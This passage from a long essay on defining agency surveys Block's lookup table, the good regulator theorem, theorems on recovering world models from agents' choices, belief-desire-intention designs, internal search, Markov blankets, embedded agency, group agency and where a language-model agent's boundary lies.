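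Block replies that the machine only has to be possible in principle, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. Amending the claim to say that an intelligent system must avoid this explosive growth would concede his point, because that is a condition on how the system works inside. He also doubts the amendment would work. A computer that predicted your replies by calculating the path of every particle in your body would need no table, and Block thinks it wouldn't be intelligent either.

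This is a convincing defence of step 5. But the size of the table still matters when we study real systems, because a machine that fits in a room and replies sensibly to everything can't be working from a complete table. Its behaviour is therefore some evidence of what is inside it. Several theorems are attempts to establish how strong that evidence is.

### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970) presents the most famous of these theorems and concludes from it that the brain must learn by forming models of its surroundings.

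The theorem concerns a system in state *S*, a regulator that gives a response *R*, and an outcome *Z* that depends on both. In a heated house, *S* could be the weather, *R* the heater's setting and *Z* the temperature indoors. A regulator does well if the outcome varies little, and Conant and Ashby measure the variation by its entropy:

*H*(*Z*) = −Σ *P*(*z*) log *P*(*z*), summed over all outcomes *z*.

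A regulator is optimal if no other regulator has a lower entropy. According to the theorem, the simplest optimal regulator follows a mapping *h* from *S* to *R*, so it gives exactly one response to each state of the system.

To prove this, suppose that in cold weather an optimal heater sometimes uses setting 3 and sometimes setting 4, and that these lead to different temperatures. The temperature would vary less if the heater more often used the setting that leads to whichever of the two temperatures is already more common overall, so the heater can't have been optimal. An optimal heater's responses to cold weather must therefore all lead to the same temperature, so it can use just one of them.

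This proves only that a regulator doesn't need to act at random. Conant and Ashby call *h* a model of the system, but *h* may give the same response to every state. A brick that holds a door open responds in the same way to every gust of wind. The door never moves, so the entropy is zero, and by this standard the brick is a model of the wind. Conant and Ashby also admit that some optimal regulators are not models in their sense, although these are all needlessly complicated.

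*A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* quotes John Wentworth, a researcher in agent foundations, as saying that the theorem's title and summary may be the most misleading he has seen on a mathematics paper. He objects that making a model usually means reconstructing a system's variables and structure from information about them, and that the theorem's claim is false in this sense.

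The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg imagined simple vehicles that illustrate the same point. One has a light sensor on each side, and each sensor drives the wheel on the opposite side. A lamp to the left makes the right wheel turn faster, so the vehicle swings towards the lamp. Nothing in the vehicle predicts the effect of turning. Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, treat such vehicles as counterexamples to the good regulator idea. They accept that an observer can describe a vehicle as if it had a model, much as we can read a machine's internal states as beliefs, but they distinguish this from a model that the vehicle itself implements.

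### What an agent must know to cope with change

Keeping something constant may be too easy to require a model. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers a harder task, in which the agent must keep doing well when someone changes its surroundings.

Richens and Everitt model the environment as a set of variables that affect one another. The agent observes some of them and makes one decision, and its utility depends on the decision and on the variables. An experimenter changes the environment, for instance by fixing a variable at some value or choosing at random between several such changes, and tells the agent what the change is. The agent's regret is how far it falls short of the best policy. Richens and Everitt prove that for almost all such environments, if the agent has no regret after any of these changes, the experimenter can work out from its choices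 every causal link and every probability among the variables that affect its utility. If the agent has a little regret, the experimenter can work out an approximate version, with errors that grow in proportion to the regret.

Here is a simplified example of how choices can reveal probabilities. A gambler wins a point if she guesses correctly whether a lamp is on. We tell her that we will switch it off with probability *q* and otherwise leave it alone. If *p* is the probability that it is on when left alone, she should guess "on" as long as

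(1 − *q*) · *p* > 1/2.

We raise *q* slowly, and she changes her guess at *q* = 3/8. That means 5/8 × *p* = 1/2, so *p* is 0.8. By changing other variables as well, we could find out which of them affect the lamp.

Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has had a certain treatment. To judge the patients' risks well from the first day, without trial and error, she has to know how the treatment, diseases and symptoms affect one another.

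The proof has two large restrictions. It requires the agent to cope with changes to every variable in the environment, which no real doctor could do. It also assumes that the decision doesn't affect any variable that matters for utility, so it covers a doctor who assesses patients but not one who treats them. Richens and Everitt expect they can lift this second restriction.

### Reading a world model off an agent's choices

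Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study agents whose actions change the world. Their environment has a finite number of states. If the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, it moves to state *s*′ with a fixed probability *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*). The agent always sees which state it is in, and it can get from any state to any other. A world model is an estimate of all these probabilities, with a limit on the error in each.

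The agent receives a goal as an instruction. The simplest goal is to reach a certain state, either at the next step or eventually. Longer goals string such subgoals together or offer a choice between several strings, and the *depth* of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest string. The regret bound requires that for every goal up to depth *n*,

*P*(success) ≥ (1 − δ) × the highest *P*(success) that any policy could reach.

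An agent with δ = 0 is optimal, and one with δ = 0.2 succeeds at least 80 per cent as often as an optimal one.

Suppose we want to know what a robot has learned about an unreliable vending machine, which delivers a can with probability *p* when the robot presses the button. We give the robot a goal with two alternatives. It can raise its left arm, press the button ten times and get at most *k* cans, or raise its right arm, press the button ten times and get more than *k*. It has to raise an arm before pressing the button, so its first movement shows which alternative it has chosen. If *p* is 0.7, the probabilities are as follows.

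| *k* | At most *k* cans | More than *k* cans | Arm that an optimal robot raises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Right |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Right |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Left |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Left |

We estimate *p* as 7/10 because the robot switches arms at *k* = 7. An optimal robot would switch there for any *p* between about 0.65 and 0.74, so ten presses give only a rough estimate. A robot with δ = 0.2 would also have to switch at 7. If it raised its left arm at *k* = 6, for example, it would succeed with probability 0.35, which is less than 80 per cent of 0.65. With δ = 0.5 it could switch at 6, 7 or 8.

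Each press adds two subgoals (get to the machine and press, then see the result), and raising an arm adds one, so ten presses make a goal of depth 21. Richens and colleagues prove that for goals of depth *n* the error in the estimate is at most

√( 2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For the vending machine this gives the following limits.

| Depth of goals | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
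| 21 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| 201 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| 2,001 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

So an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate on long enough goals must still have accurate information about the world. Rare events are an exception. If the machine delivered a can once in a thousand presses, the limit on the error for an optimal agent at depth 201 would be about 0.003, three times the probability itself.

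None of this holds for short-sighted agents, which care only about the state they reach at the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that an optimal short-sighted agent's choices can't be used to narrow down the probabilities of different outcomes, because the agent needs to know only which action is best. If two buttons are equally likely to deliver a can, it can press either, whether that likelihood is 1 or 99 per cent. It also can't raise an arm first to show which result it is betting on, because only its first action counts.

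Richens and colleagues tested their method on randomly generated environments with 20 states and 5 actions, using agents that had learned from between 500 and 10,000 random steps. With goals of up to fifty repetitions, the average error fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. The method worked well even though every agent failed completely on some goals, and so none met the regret bound. But the agents planned with a learned model, which the method had no access to. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover a model from an agent's choices, but it gives no independent evidence about agents that were not designed to have one.

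### Random choices and hidden states

The proof assumes an agent that never acts at random and always sees the state of the world. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

If the robot may act at random, the theorem needs δ to be below 1/2. A robot that tossed a coin to decide which arm to raise would succeed half the time for every *k*, which is at least half as often as the best policy. It could therefore meet a bound of δ = 1/2 while knowing nothing about the machine. If δ is below 1/2, the robot has to favour one arm whenever one bet is much better than the other, so we can still find roughly where its preference changes.

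The result for hidden states is more surprising, because even a robot that can't tell where it is must have information about *p* if it does well on these goals. Cifuentes explains that after raising an arm, the robot can wander about and press at random. It has unlimited time, so it will eventually make ten presses at the machine, and no cleverer plan would improve its chances. It only needs to choose the right arm, and that choice depends on *p*.

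The theorem covers robots with poor senses only because its goals refer to what really happens, so the robot can succeed without ever finding out. This is a rather unnatural notion of success. If we instead stated the goals in terms of what the robot observes, and everything looked the same to it, it could be optimal and know nothing about the machine. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for taking too long might also make the result fail.

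Cifuentes also simplifies the goals. The vending-machine query covers 1,024 possible sequences of success and failure over ten presses. His version offers only two alternatives, such as getting a can on all of *r* presses or on none of *s*, which amounts to comparing *p*^*r* with (1 − *p*)^*s*. An agent therefore needs much less general ability for us to recover a model from its choices.

### Having a model and using it

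It is easy to confuse three claims here:

- *Extraction*: an observer can work out a model of the world from the system's choices.
- *Representation*: something inside the system stands for how the world works.
- *Use*: the system draws on that representation when it chooses.

The theorems prove that a world model can be extracted from the agent. Richens and colleagues note that they haven't shown that the agent uses this model, for example to plan, or established what the agent can properly be said to know.

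Block's machine helps show how large the gap is. Suppose engineers who know the vending machine well work out the best move for every goal and situation, and store the answers in a robot. If we ask this robot the same questions, it raises the same arms, and we get the same estimate of 0.7. The robot satisfies the theorem, which applies to agents of any design, but it never compares probabilities, because the engineers did that before they switched it on.

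Ordinary talk of belief implies that the agent uses what it believes. On Davidson's account, the belief that explains Larry's trip to the barber must have helped to cause it. It wouldn't be enough that an observer could deduce from Larry's movements that the barber cuts hair.

Researchers can test whether a model uses a representation by altering it and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. Richens and Everitt describe such an experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues on a language model that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model's internal activity contained a representation of the board, and when the experimenters changed it, the model's predictions changed to fit the new position. This is much better evidence of use than extraction provides. By contrast, when Arghal and colleagues changed a single layer of a maze-solving model's activity, its moves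 stayed the same. The Othello representation covers only the current state of the board, however, while a world model in the sense of the theorems must also predict what each action would do.

Mistaken beliefs are a further difficulty. The theorems recover the true probabilities because they assume that the agent succeeds, and Alice, who destroys the paintings she loves, doesn't. For such cases, Richens and colleagues suggest assuming instead that the agent does nearly as well as possible *according to its own model*. The same questions then reveal that model, whether it is true or false. This variant would fit Alice's case, but it assumes that she has a model.

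### Plans and intentions

A world model alone doesn't choose actions. A weather model, for example, only predicts the weather. Many people therefore add a condition to their definition of agency about how the system reaches its decisions.

In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the philosopher Michael Bratman argued that beliefs and desires are not enough to explain how people plan. People also need intentions, which are lasting commitments to a course of action. A woman who decides to fly to Paris on Friday, for example, then has to work out how to get to the airport. She turns down a dinner at home that evening, even though she would enjoy it, and she doesn't reconsider the trip every hour. A creature with limited time to think needs something like intentions because it can't weigh all its options again at every moment.

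In the 1990s Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff developed this idea into a design for software, the *belief-desire-intention* architecture. The program repeats a cycle:

1. It updates its beliefs with new information.
2. It lists the options that its desires and current intentions suggest.
3. It adopts some of them as intentions.
4. It carries out the next step of a plan.
5. It drops any intention that it has fulfilled or now believes to be impossible.

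A designer must decide how readily an agent should give up an intention. Rao and Georgeff distinguished a *blindly committed* agent, which keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded, from a *single-minded* one, which also gives up if it believes success is impossible. An *open-minded* agent gives up if the result is no longer one of its goals. The right choice depends on the environment. In experiments by David Kinny and Georgeff, bold agents, which finished their plans before reconsidering them, did better than cautious ones when the world changed slowly and worse when it changed fast.

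Dividing an agent into beliefs, desires and plans is a good way to explain how some agents work, but it would make a poor definition of agency. A programmer could store a thermostat's reading in a list called "beliefs" and its setting in one called "desires" without making it any more of an agent. The names have to describe what the parts do. Requiring the parts to be separate, as they are in some software, may also exclude dogs, whose brains may not separate plans from desires this way.

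### Internal search

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score highly on an objective it explicitly represents. Whether a system is an optimiser therefore depends on the algorithm it runs, not on its behaviour.

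Defining an optimiser as a system that compares options handles several awkward cases well. Neither Filan's bottle cap nor his liver compares options, so neither is an optimiser. A chess program is an optimiser if it examines possible moves and scores them, but not if it looks up stored moves.

However, a satnav also meets the definition, because it searches through routes for the quickest one, and few people would call it an agent. It is also unclear what counts as *explicitly* representing an objective. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, raised this objection in 2020 and asked what, if anything, a human brain represents explicitly. Nobody can point to where Larry's brain represents the goal of getting a haircut, so we can't easily apply the definition to him.

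Ngo instead proposed six traits, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser degree.

| Trait | What it involves | Someone or something with little of it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | Understanding that one is part of the world and affects it | A detailed model of physics that leaves itself out |
| Planning | Considering many sequences of actions, including long ones | A program that considers only one type of plan |
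| Consequentialism | Choosing plans by the value of their outcomes | A person who keeps a promise whatever happens |
| Scale | Taking account of distant and long-term effects | A system that cares only about the next few minutes |
| Coherence | Working as a whole towards one plan | A person torn between two goals |
| Flexibility | Changing plans as circumstances change | A system that makes one plan and never revises it |

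A calculator probably has none of these traits. A satnav is consequentialist to a limited extent, because it reroutes drivers when a road is congested. Ngo doesn't claim that the list is precise or complete, and he expects some systems to score highly on one trait and poorly on another.

The list suits his question of whether advanced AI would seek power better than it suits a general definition of agency. Scale and coherence affect how dangerous an agent might be, but someone who wants only to finish a crossword is as much an agent as someone who wants to found an empire. Planning and flexibility are closer to what we ordinarily look for in an agent.

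### Whether agent-like behaviour implies an agent-like design

It matters whether a definition uses behaviour or design, because a system can behave like an agent without being built like one. In 2019 Scott Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture, and he recognised the lookup table as a counterexample to a simple yes. He suggested that the table's history might still contain something agent-like, since somebody had to fill in the table. Kenton and colleagues similarly count a thermostat as an agent only together with its creation process.

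Block had already noticed an exception, because the stored conversations could logically have arisen by chance, though with so many entries this is extremely unlikely. Behaviour could therefore be overwhelming evidence that a system's past included an agent without logically implying it. That agent might be the programmer rather than the machine.

In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024), Alex Altair considers the other obvious remedy, limiting the length of a policy's description. A table covering every sequence of a hundred yes-or-no observations needs about 10³⁰ entries, while a program that plans may take up a few pages. If a short policy does well in many different environments, it can't have stored all its answers, and Altair hopes to prove that it must have something like the structure of an agent.

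Richens and colleagues show that a capable policy must carry information about the world, but they don't show that it searches. AlphaGo's policy network plays well without looking ahead, which suggests that a reasonably compact system can replace much of its search with learned reactions. But Richens and colleagues also cite evidence that some networks learn to plan without being designed to.

Block's particle simulator is a harder case than the table. Its program could be short compared with the range of behaviour it produces, and would contain no stored replies. But if it calculates every particle in a planner's brain, the calculation reproduces the brain's organisation. One could reasonably say that the simulator therefore contains an agent-like design, even though that design isn't in the program somebody wrote.

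### The digger wasp

The sphex wasp has long been the standard example of a creature that seems to plan but only runs through a routine, because it supposedly rechecks its burrow for as long as someone keeps moving its prey.

Fred Keijzer, in *The Sphex Story* (2013), traced this anecdote to its origins and found it unreliable. The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre reported the behaviour in 1879, in wasps that hunt crickets. He moved one wasp's cricket about forty times, and each time she went into the burrow to check it. But when he tried the experiment on another colony, the wasps dragged the cricket straight in after two or three attempts. Later studies, the last from 1985, also gave mixed results. Wasps do repeat the routine, but not always, and it changes as they repeat it. Keijzer argues that philosophers and cognitive scientists kept retelling the simple version because it contrasted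 so clearly with human intelligence.

He also thinks the repetition may be useful to the wasp. Checking the burrow again is reasonable if something keeps disturbing the entrance. Any verdict that relies on her repeating herself for ever is therefore too confident, including the verdict that she fails Kenton and colleagues' test. The evidence doesn't show that she plans either, and one story isn't enough to settle the question.

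### Skill without deliberation

Human beings often act without weighing up options. A fielder in baseball who runs to catch a high ball seems to need a prediction of where it will land. In 1968 the physicist Seville Chapman pointed out an easier way. If we ignore air resistance, and θ is the angle at which someone standing at the landing place has to look up to see the ball, then after time *t*

tan θ = *g* · *t* / (2*v*),

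where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *v* is the ball's horizontal speed. Both are constant, so from the right place tan θ grows at a steady rate. If its growth speeds up, the ball is going to land behind the fielder, and if its growth slows down, the ball will land in front. He can therefore reach the right place by running so as to keep the growth steady, without predicting anything.

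A fielder who does this resembles Braitenberg's vehicle more than a chess program. He doesn't search through possible places to stand, so for those few seconds he isn't an optimiser in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. But catching the ball is about as clear a case of intentional action as there is.

An agent need not deliberate before every action, but an action must be connected in some way to a plan. The ability to deliberate is not enough, because a man who can plan his holidays may still blink or sneeze without acting. Bratman's account supplies the connection, since plans are usually partial and leave the details for later. A fielder intends to catch the ball, and this intention starts his run and would stop it if the umpire ended play. He runs in order to get the batter out, even though no deliberation guides his individual steps.

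This explains skilled action in creatures that also make plans, but not in creatures that have only routines. Such creatures may still do things in the everyday sense, as an ant does when it builds a nest, so a definition that requires planning is narrower than the ordinary idea of an agent.

### The eight test cases

The table applies the two main conditions separately.

| System | Does it use a model of what its actions would do? | Does it search through options? |
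|---|---|---|
| Falling stone | No | No |
| Thermostat | No | No |
| Bacterium | Probably not | No |
| Sphex wasp | Unknown | Unknown |
| AlphaZero | Yes, the rules of its game | Yes |
| Corporation | Yes, in its forecasts and its employees' heads | Yes, when managers compare plans |
| Language model | Sometimes, but hard to prove | Yes, when it compares plans before acting |
| Human | Yes | Often, but not in every action |

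Horibe and Suzuki mention that when *E. coli* gets warmer, it turns down the genes it uses for respiration, in anticipation of a lack of oxygen. Bacteria can evolve to weaken this response if warmth and low oxygen stop occurring together. But the response anticipates changes in the surroundings, not the effects of the bacterium's own actions, and it is acquired through evolution rather than learned by the individual bacterium.

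By ordinary judgement, a definition based on internal search still wrongly counts the satnav as an agent, and any definition that requires a plan wrongly excludes the ant. A language model that writes out several plans and picks the best one has clearly searched, but the search is internal only if we treat the text it writes as part of the system.

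## Where an agent ends and whose goals it pursues

To decide whether the text a language model writes is part of the model, we need to know where the system ends. A thermostat raises the separate problem of whose goal it pursues, because somebody else chose the temperature it keeps.

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), make both matters part of their definition. They propose three conditions for being an agent:

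- *individuality*: the system marks itself off from its surroundings, without an observer having to draw the line;
- *interactional asymmetry*: the system is the source of its activity;
- *normativity*: the system acts according to goals or norms of its own.

A bacterium meets all three conditions. It keeps rebuilding its own membrane, swims by turning its own flagella, and dies if it goes too long without food. A thermostat does not meet them all, because a factory made its case, a householder chose its setting, and a cold room does it no harm.

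Barandiaran and colleagues also describe the kind of organisation that would produce these features. The system must be a network of processes, each of which depends on another, helps another to continue, and would run down if cut off from the rest. In a bacterium, for example, the membrane holds the chemicals together and their reactions renew the membrane. The network must also depend on something outside itself, and it must change how it interacts with its environment in ways that help to keep some of its processes going.

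The definition applies to one interaction at a time, so the same creature can be an agent in one and not in another.

| Interaction | Individual? | Source? | Own norm? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas filling a container | No | No | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Person having a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

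### Markov blankets

The best-known attempt to find an agent's boundary mathematically uses *Markov blankets*, which Judea Pearl introduced in 1988 to simplify reasoning about probabilities. Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, explain them with a burglar alarm:

- burglar → movement ← cat
- movement → alarm ← power surge
- alarm → John's call ← John's tinnitus

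Movement or a power surge can set off the alarm. John, a neighbour, phones the owner when he hears it, but his tinnitus sometimes makes him phone when it is silent.

A variable's Markov blanket consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. Once we know the state of the blanket, nothing else in the network adds information about the variable. The blanket of John's call is the alarm and his tinnitus. The blanket of movement is the burglar, the cat, the alarm and the power surge.

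The surge belongs there even though it neither causes movement nor results from it. Suppose movement and a surge are independent, each with a probability of 0.1, and the alarm rings exactly when at least one occurs. If the alarm rings, the probability of movement rises to 0.1/0.19, or about 0.53. If we then learn there was a surge, the probability of movement falls back to 0.1.

The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues use blankets to separate living things from their surroundings, and divide each blanket into sensory and active states. *Is the Free-Energy Principle a Formal Theory of Semantics?* distinguishes sensory states, which internal states do not cause, from active states, which external states do not cause. *Multiscale integration* identifies a cell's blanket with its membrane.

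According to the *free energy principle*, we can then interpret the internal states as beliefs about what lies outside. Let *y* be a sensory reading, *x* an external state, *p* a model of how the two go together, and *q* the probabilities that the internal state represents. The free energy is

*F* = Σ *q*(*x*) ln[*q*(*x*) / *p*(*x*, *y*)], summed over all *x*.

Suppose that a bacterium's model assigns a probability of 0.9 to food being near, and that its sensor reads "high" with probability 0.8 when food is near and 0.2 when it is not. The sensor reads "low". If the bacterium's belief stays at 0.9, *F* is 1.47. If the belief moves to 0.69, the value Bayes' rule gives, *F* falls to 1.35. No other belief gives a lower *F*, so the bacterium can reduce it further only by changing the reading. If it swims to where the sensor reads "high", *F* can fall to 0.30.

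A goal here is a kind of expectation. The bacterium seeks food because, under its model, food is usually near. The mathematical basis of this interpretation is disputed. In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2021) found that different papers had defined the blanket in ways that are not equivalent. They also gave counterexamples to the original form of a central result, and concluded that interpreting internal states as Bayesian beliefs was not sufficiently justified. Friston and his colleagues have since added assumptions.

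### Blankets around things that are not agents

Bruineberg and colleagues object that a blanket in a model need not match any boundary in the world. Their example is the knee-jerk reflex. Neurons in the spine make the leg kick if a doctor's hammer strikes the knee or if the patient's brain sends a command:

hammer → spinal neurons ← command

The hammer is another cause of the command's effect, so it belongs to the command's Markov blanket. If that blanket is the patient's boundary, the hammer is part of the boundary.

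The blanket depends on how finely we divide the causes. If we add the tendon between the hammer and the neurons, the tendon replaces the hammer in the blanket, which seems more sensible. But if we then add the nerve from the tendon, and then the chemicals at the last synapse, the boundary moves inwards each time.

Friston made similar choices when he simulated a "primordial soup" of drifting, interacting particles. He picked the eight most densely connected particles as the internal states, then identified their blanket. The result looked like a cell inside a membrane. Bruineberg and colleagues point out that he ignored all forces between particles except the electrochemical ones, and that short-range forces made a surrounding layer unsurprising.

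*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* distinguishes "Pearl blankets", which are features of a model, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be boundaries in the world. *The empire strikes back* (2021) replies that both are the same construct, applied first to fixed variables and then to systems that change over time. That may be so, but we still have to choose which model of a patient's knee to use.

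Even if every blanket were a real boundary, there would be too many blankets to pick out agents. Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018), in *The Markov blankets of life*, suggest that we can think of any system with a blanket as at least a rudimentary agent. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) extends blankets to things whose material keeps changing, such as flames and travelling waves. *One person's modus ponens* (2022), which defends the free energy principle, reports a proof that essentially all systems have blankets as their number of dimensions grows, if we allow "soft" blankets that leak a little.

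This generality suits a principle of physics, but it means that a Markov blanket can't distinguish agents from other things. Also requiring the system to minimise free energy doesn't help much, because researchers have described both the Earth's climate and the Watt governor, a pair of spinning weights that regulates a steam engine, in these terms.

### Agents inside their environment

The mathematics of expected utility assumes a boundary, with a policy on one side and an environment on the other. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) explain what is lost when we drop this assumption. They contrast Alexei, who plays a video game, with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to change. Alexei sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so he can hold the whole game in his mind and never has to think about himself. Emmy is smaller than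 her world, is made of the same materials, and has no controller.

Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a learning agent, resembles Alexei. It considers every computable environment, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. But AIXI itself is not computable. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that an environment containing a second AIXI is therefore not among those the first considers, so the guarantees about the first one's performance no longer apply.

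For Emmy, even choosing is hard to define. Suppose she can take a five-dollar or a ten-dollar note and wants only money. To find the expected value of taking the ten, we would normally calculate

*P*(outcome | takes ten) = *P*(outcome and takes ten) / *P*(takes ten).

If she knows herself well enough to be certain that she will take the five, this is 0/0.

Replacing probabilities with proofs leads to a stranger failure. Suppose a program looks for a proof of how much it would get by taking each note. It takes the five if it can prove that the five is worth more, and otherwise takes the ten. Let *S* be the statement "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0".

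1. If the program found a proof of *S*, it would take the five.
2. It would then get 5, so the first half of *S* would be true.
3. It would not take the ten, so the second half would be true too, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition is true.
4. The program can work all this out, so it can prove that a proof of *S* would make *S* true.
5. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, it can therefore prove *S*.

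Given enough time, the program finds the proof and takes the five. Alexei avoids this problem because his model of the game doesn't include him.

Demski and Garrabrant add that a large world may contain copies of Emmy. If two robots run the same program and have had the same experiences, it is unclear whether each controls one body or both. The answer depends on where we draw the boundary of "yourself", which the physics of the two robots does not determine. A boundary may still be good even if nothing guarantees it in advance. Humans are also embedded in the world, and the skin is a good boundary for most purposes.

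### A corporation and its members

Skin is less useful for finding the boundary of a corporation. On Barandiaran and colleagues' definition, the parts of a system are processes, so the parts of a firm would be activities such as selling, invoicing and paying wages. An employee survives if she leaves the firm, but her invoicing stops if nobody sells anything or pays her. Her work is therefore part of the firm, while most of her life is not. The definition allows systems to overlap in this way.

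The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argued in *Group Agency* (2011) that a firm's beliefs and goals are not just shorthand for those of its members. For them, an agent needs states that represent the world, states that motivate it, and the capacity to act on both, and a well-organised group can have all three.

In one of Pettit's examples, the employees who own a company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to pay for a safety measure. They agree that they should do so only if the danger is serious, the measure would work and the loss is bearable.

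| | Serious danger? | Would it work? | Bearable loss? | Give up the rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First employee | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Second employee | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Third employee | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's four answers contradict one another, although each employee is consistent. The company can avoid the contradiction by voting on the first three questions and deriving the fourth answer from the results, but it then decides to give up the pay rise even though every employee opposes doing so. List and Pettit proved that no procedure can guarantee complete and consistent group judgements if it treats all members and all questions alike and settles each question only by the members' views on it.

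A company can therefore hold a view that none of its members holds, and predicting its decisions requires knowing that view as well as theirs. This is a good reason to draw an agent's boundary around the company, but it doesn't show that the company's goals are its own, since its members chose its decision procedure and can change it.

### A language model, its character and its software

With a language model, "the agent" could mean at least three things. The first is the model itself, meaning its fixed parameters. The second is the character the text portrays, such as a helpful assistant or a pirate. The third is the whole system, including the software that supplies instructions, carries out searches, stores notes and runs the model again.

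Suppose such a system spends a week looking for a cheap flight. Each morning the software gives the model the previous day's notes, and the model decides where to look next. On Wednesday the developer replaces the model with a newer one, and the search continues. No single set of parameters pursued the goal all week, and the parameters kept no record of it. The notes and the software preserved the goal from day to day, so the whole system is the best candidate for the agent.

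Now suppose a novelist asks the same system for a villain's speech. The villain wants to burn down a city, but nothing in the system is working towards a fire. The villain's goal is fictional, like Macbeth's. If the software carried out whatever the villain decided to do, the difference between this goal and a real one would disappear, because the villain's goal would determine real actions.

One model may take part in thousands of conversations at once, which makes Demski and Garrabrant's problem about copies a practical one. The right boundary for the agent depends on the question being asked. Someone who wants to know whether the model tends to flatter people should study the parameters, which all the conversations share, but should study one run and its notes to find out whether the flight will be booked.

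### Being the source of an action

Once we have a boundary, we can ask whether the activity comes from inside it. Supplying the energy is not a good test, as the soaring vulture showed for Rosenblueth and colleagues' definition. Barandiaran and colleagues also reject a statistical test that checks whether changes in the system regularly come before changes in its surroundings. Someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it move in almost the same way, because gravity and the air determine both paths except for a split second at the edge.

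Their own answer is that an agent *modulates* its interaction with the environment. Let *S* be the state of the system and *E* the state of the environment. Each affects the other:

d*S*/d*t* = *F*(*S*, *E*), d*E*/d*t* = *G*(*S*, *E*).

So far the two have the same status. But the form of *F* and *G* depends on background conditions, and the agent can sometimes change a few of these. When the diver pushes off, she goes from interacting with solid ground to falling freely, and can then let gravity move her. A bacterium changes how the water moves it by changing the rotation of its flagella.

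A thermostat also seems to meet this condition, because closing its switch changes how the heater affects the room. We could exclude it by treating the switch's position as one more variable in *S*, because then nothing modulates anything. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that the modeller often decides what is a variable and what is a background condition. Until someone finds a principled way to decide, this condition can't do much to exclude the thermostat, and the definition has to rely on the condition about norms instead.

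### Goals of one's own

In *Machines, Plants and Animals* (1999), Dretske explained what the thermostat lacks. Many thermostats contain a metal strip that bends as the room cools and closes a switch, which turns on the heating. The bend indicates that the room is cold, but that is not why it turns on the heating. It does so because an electrician connected the strip to the heater. If he had connected it to a doorbell, the same bend would have rung the bell. The electrician chose the heater because the bend indicates cold, but that meaning plays no part in how the thermostat works.

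A bird that gets sick after eating a monarch butterfly learns to avoid butterflies that look like it. A brain state that indicates the wing pattern comes to control the bird's behaviour because the bird has experienced that pattern together with sickness. Dretske concluded that the bird acts for a reason of its own. On his account, plants, like thermostats, do not. Natural selection has connected plants' internal states to useful responses, much as the electrician connected the thermostat's strip, but the individual plant has learned nothing.

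In *A Critique of Cybernetics* (1953), the philosopher Hans Jonas accused Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow of confusing having a purpose with serving one. Their torpedo exists whether it is chasing a ship or lying in a rack, but a living thing ceases to exist if it stops taking in and transforming matter, so it has something at stake in what it does.

Barandiaran and colleagues build their third condition on this idea. Some things are good or bad for a bacterium because its organisation can continue only under certain conditions. It can fail to find food, for example, whereas a planet cannot fail to obey the law of gravity. Barandiaran (2025) adds in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* that such systems stay far from equilibrium, so goals take the place of equilibria. This distinguishes a bacterium, which is dead once it reaches equilibrium with its surroundings, from the marble in a bowl.

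Self-maintenance explains some human goals much less well. A hunger striker, for example, damages her body to achieve a goal of her own. Barandiaran and colleagues allow for this by letting other self-sustaining patterns, including habits and social ways of life, supply an agent's norms, so her political commitments could count. But compulsive hand-washing also sustains itself, and many people who have this compulsion would say that it is not a goal of theirs. A theory that includes habits therefore needs some further way to tell which of them reflect the person's own goals.

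### Copies, designed organisms and trained systems

Suppose chemists assemble an exact copy of a living bacterium. The copy has no ancestors, but it needs food as much as the original does and swims towards it. If norms come from self-maintenance, the copy has goals from its first moment. So does a new bacterium that the chemists design to digest spilled oil, because it too has needs of its own. A designer's purpose therefore doesn't prevent a thing from having other goals, which may conflict with that purpose.

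Dretske's account has more trouble with copies. Davidson imagined that lightning turned a dead tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica would walk to Davidson's house and greet his friends, but none of its internal states would have gained control of its movements through learning. On Dretske's account, it would at first do nothing for reasons, although nobody could find any present difference between it and a man who acted for reasons. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a definition to match ordinary judgement.

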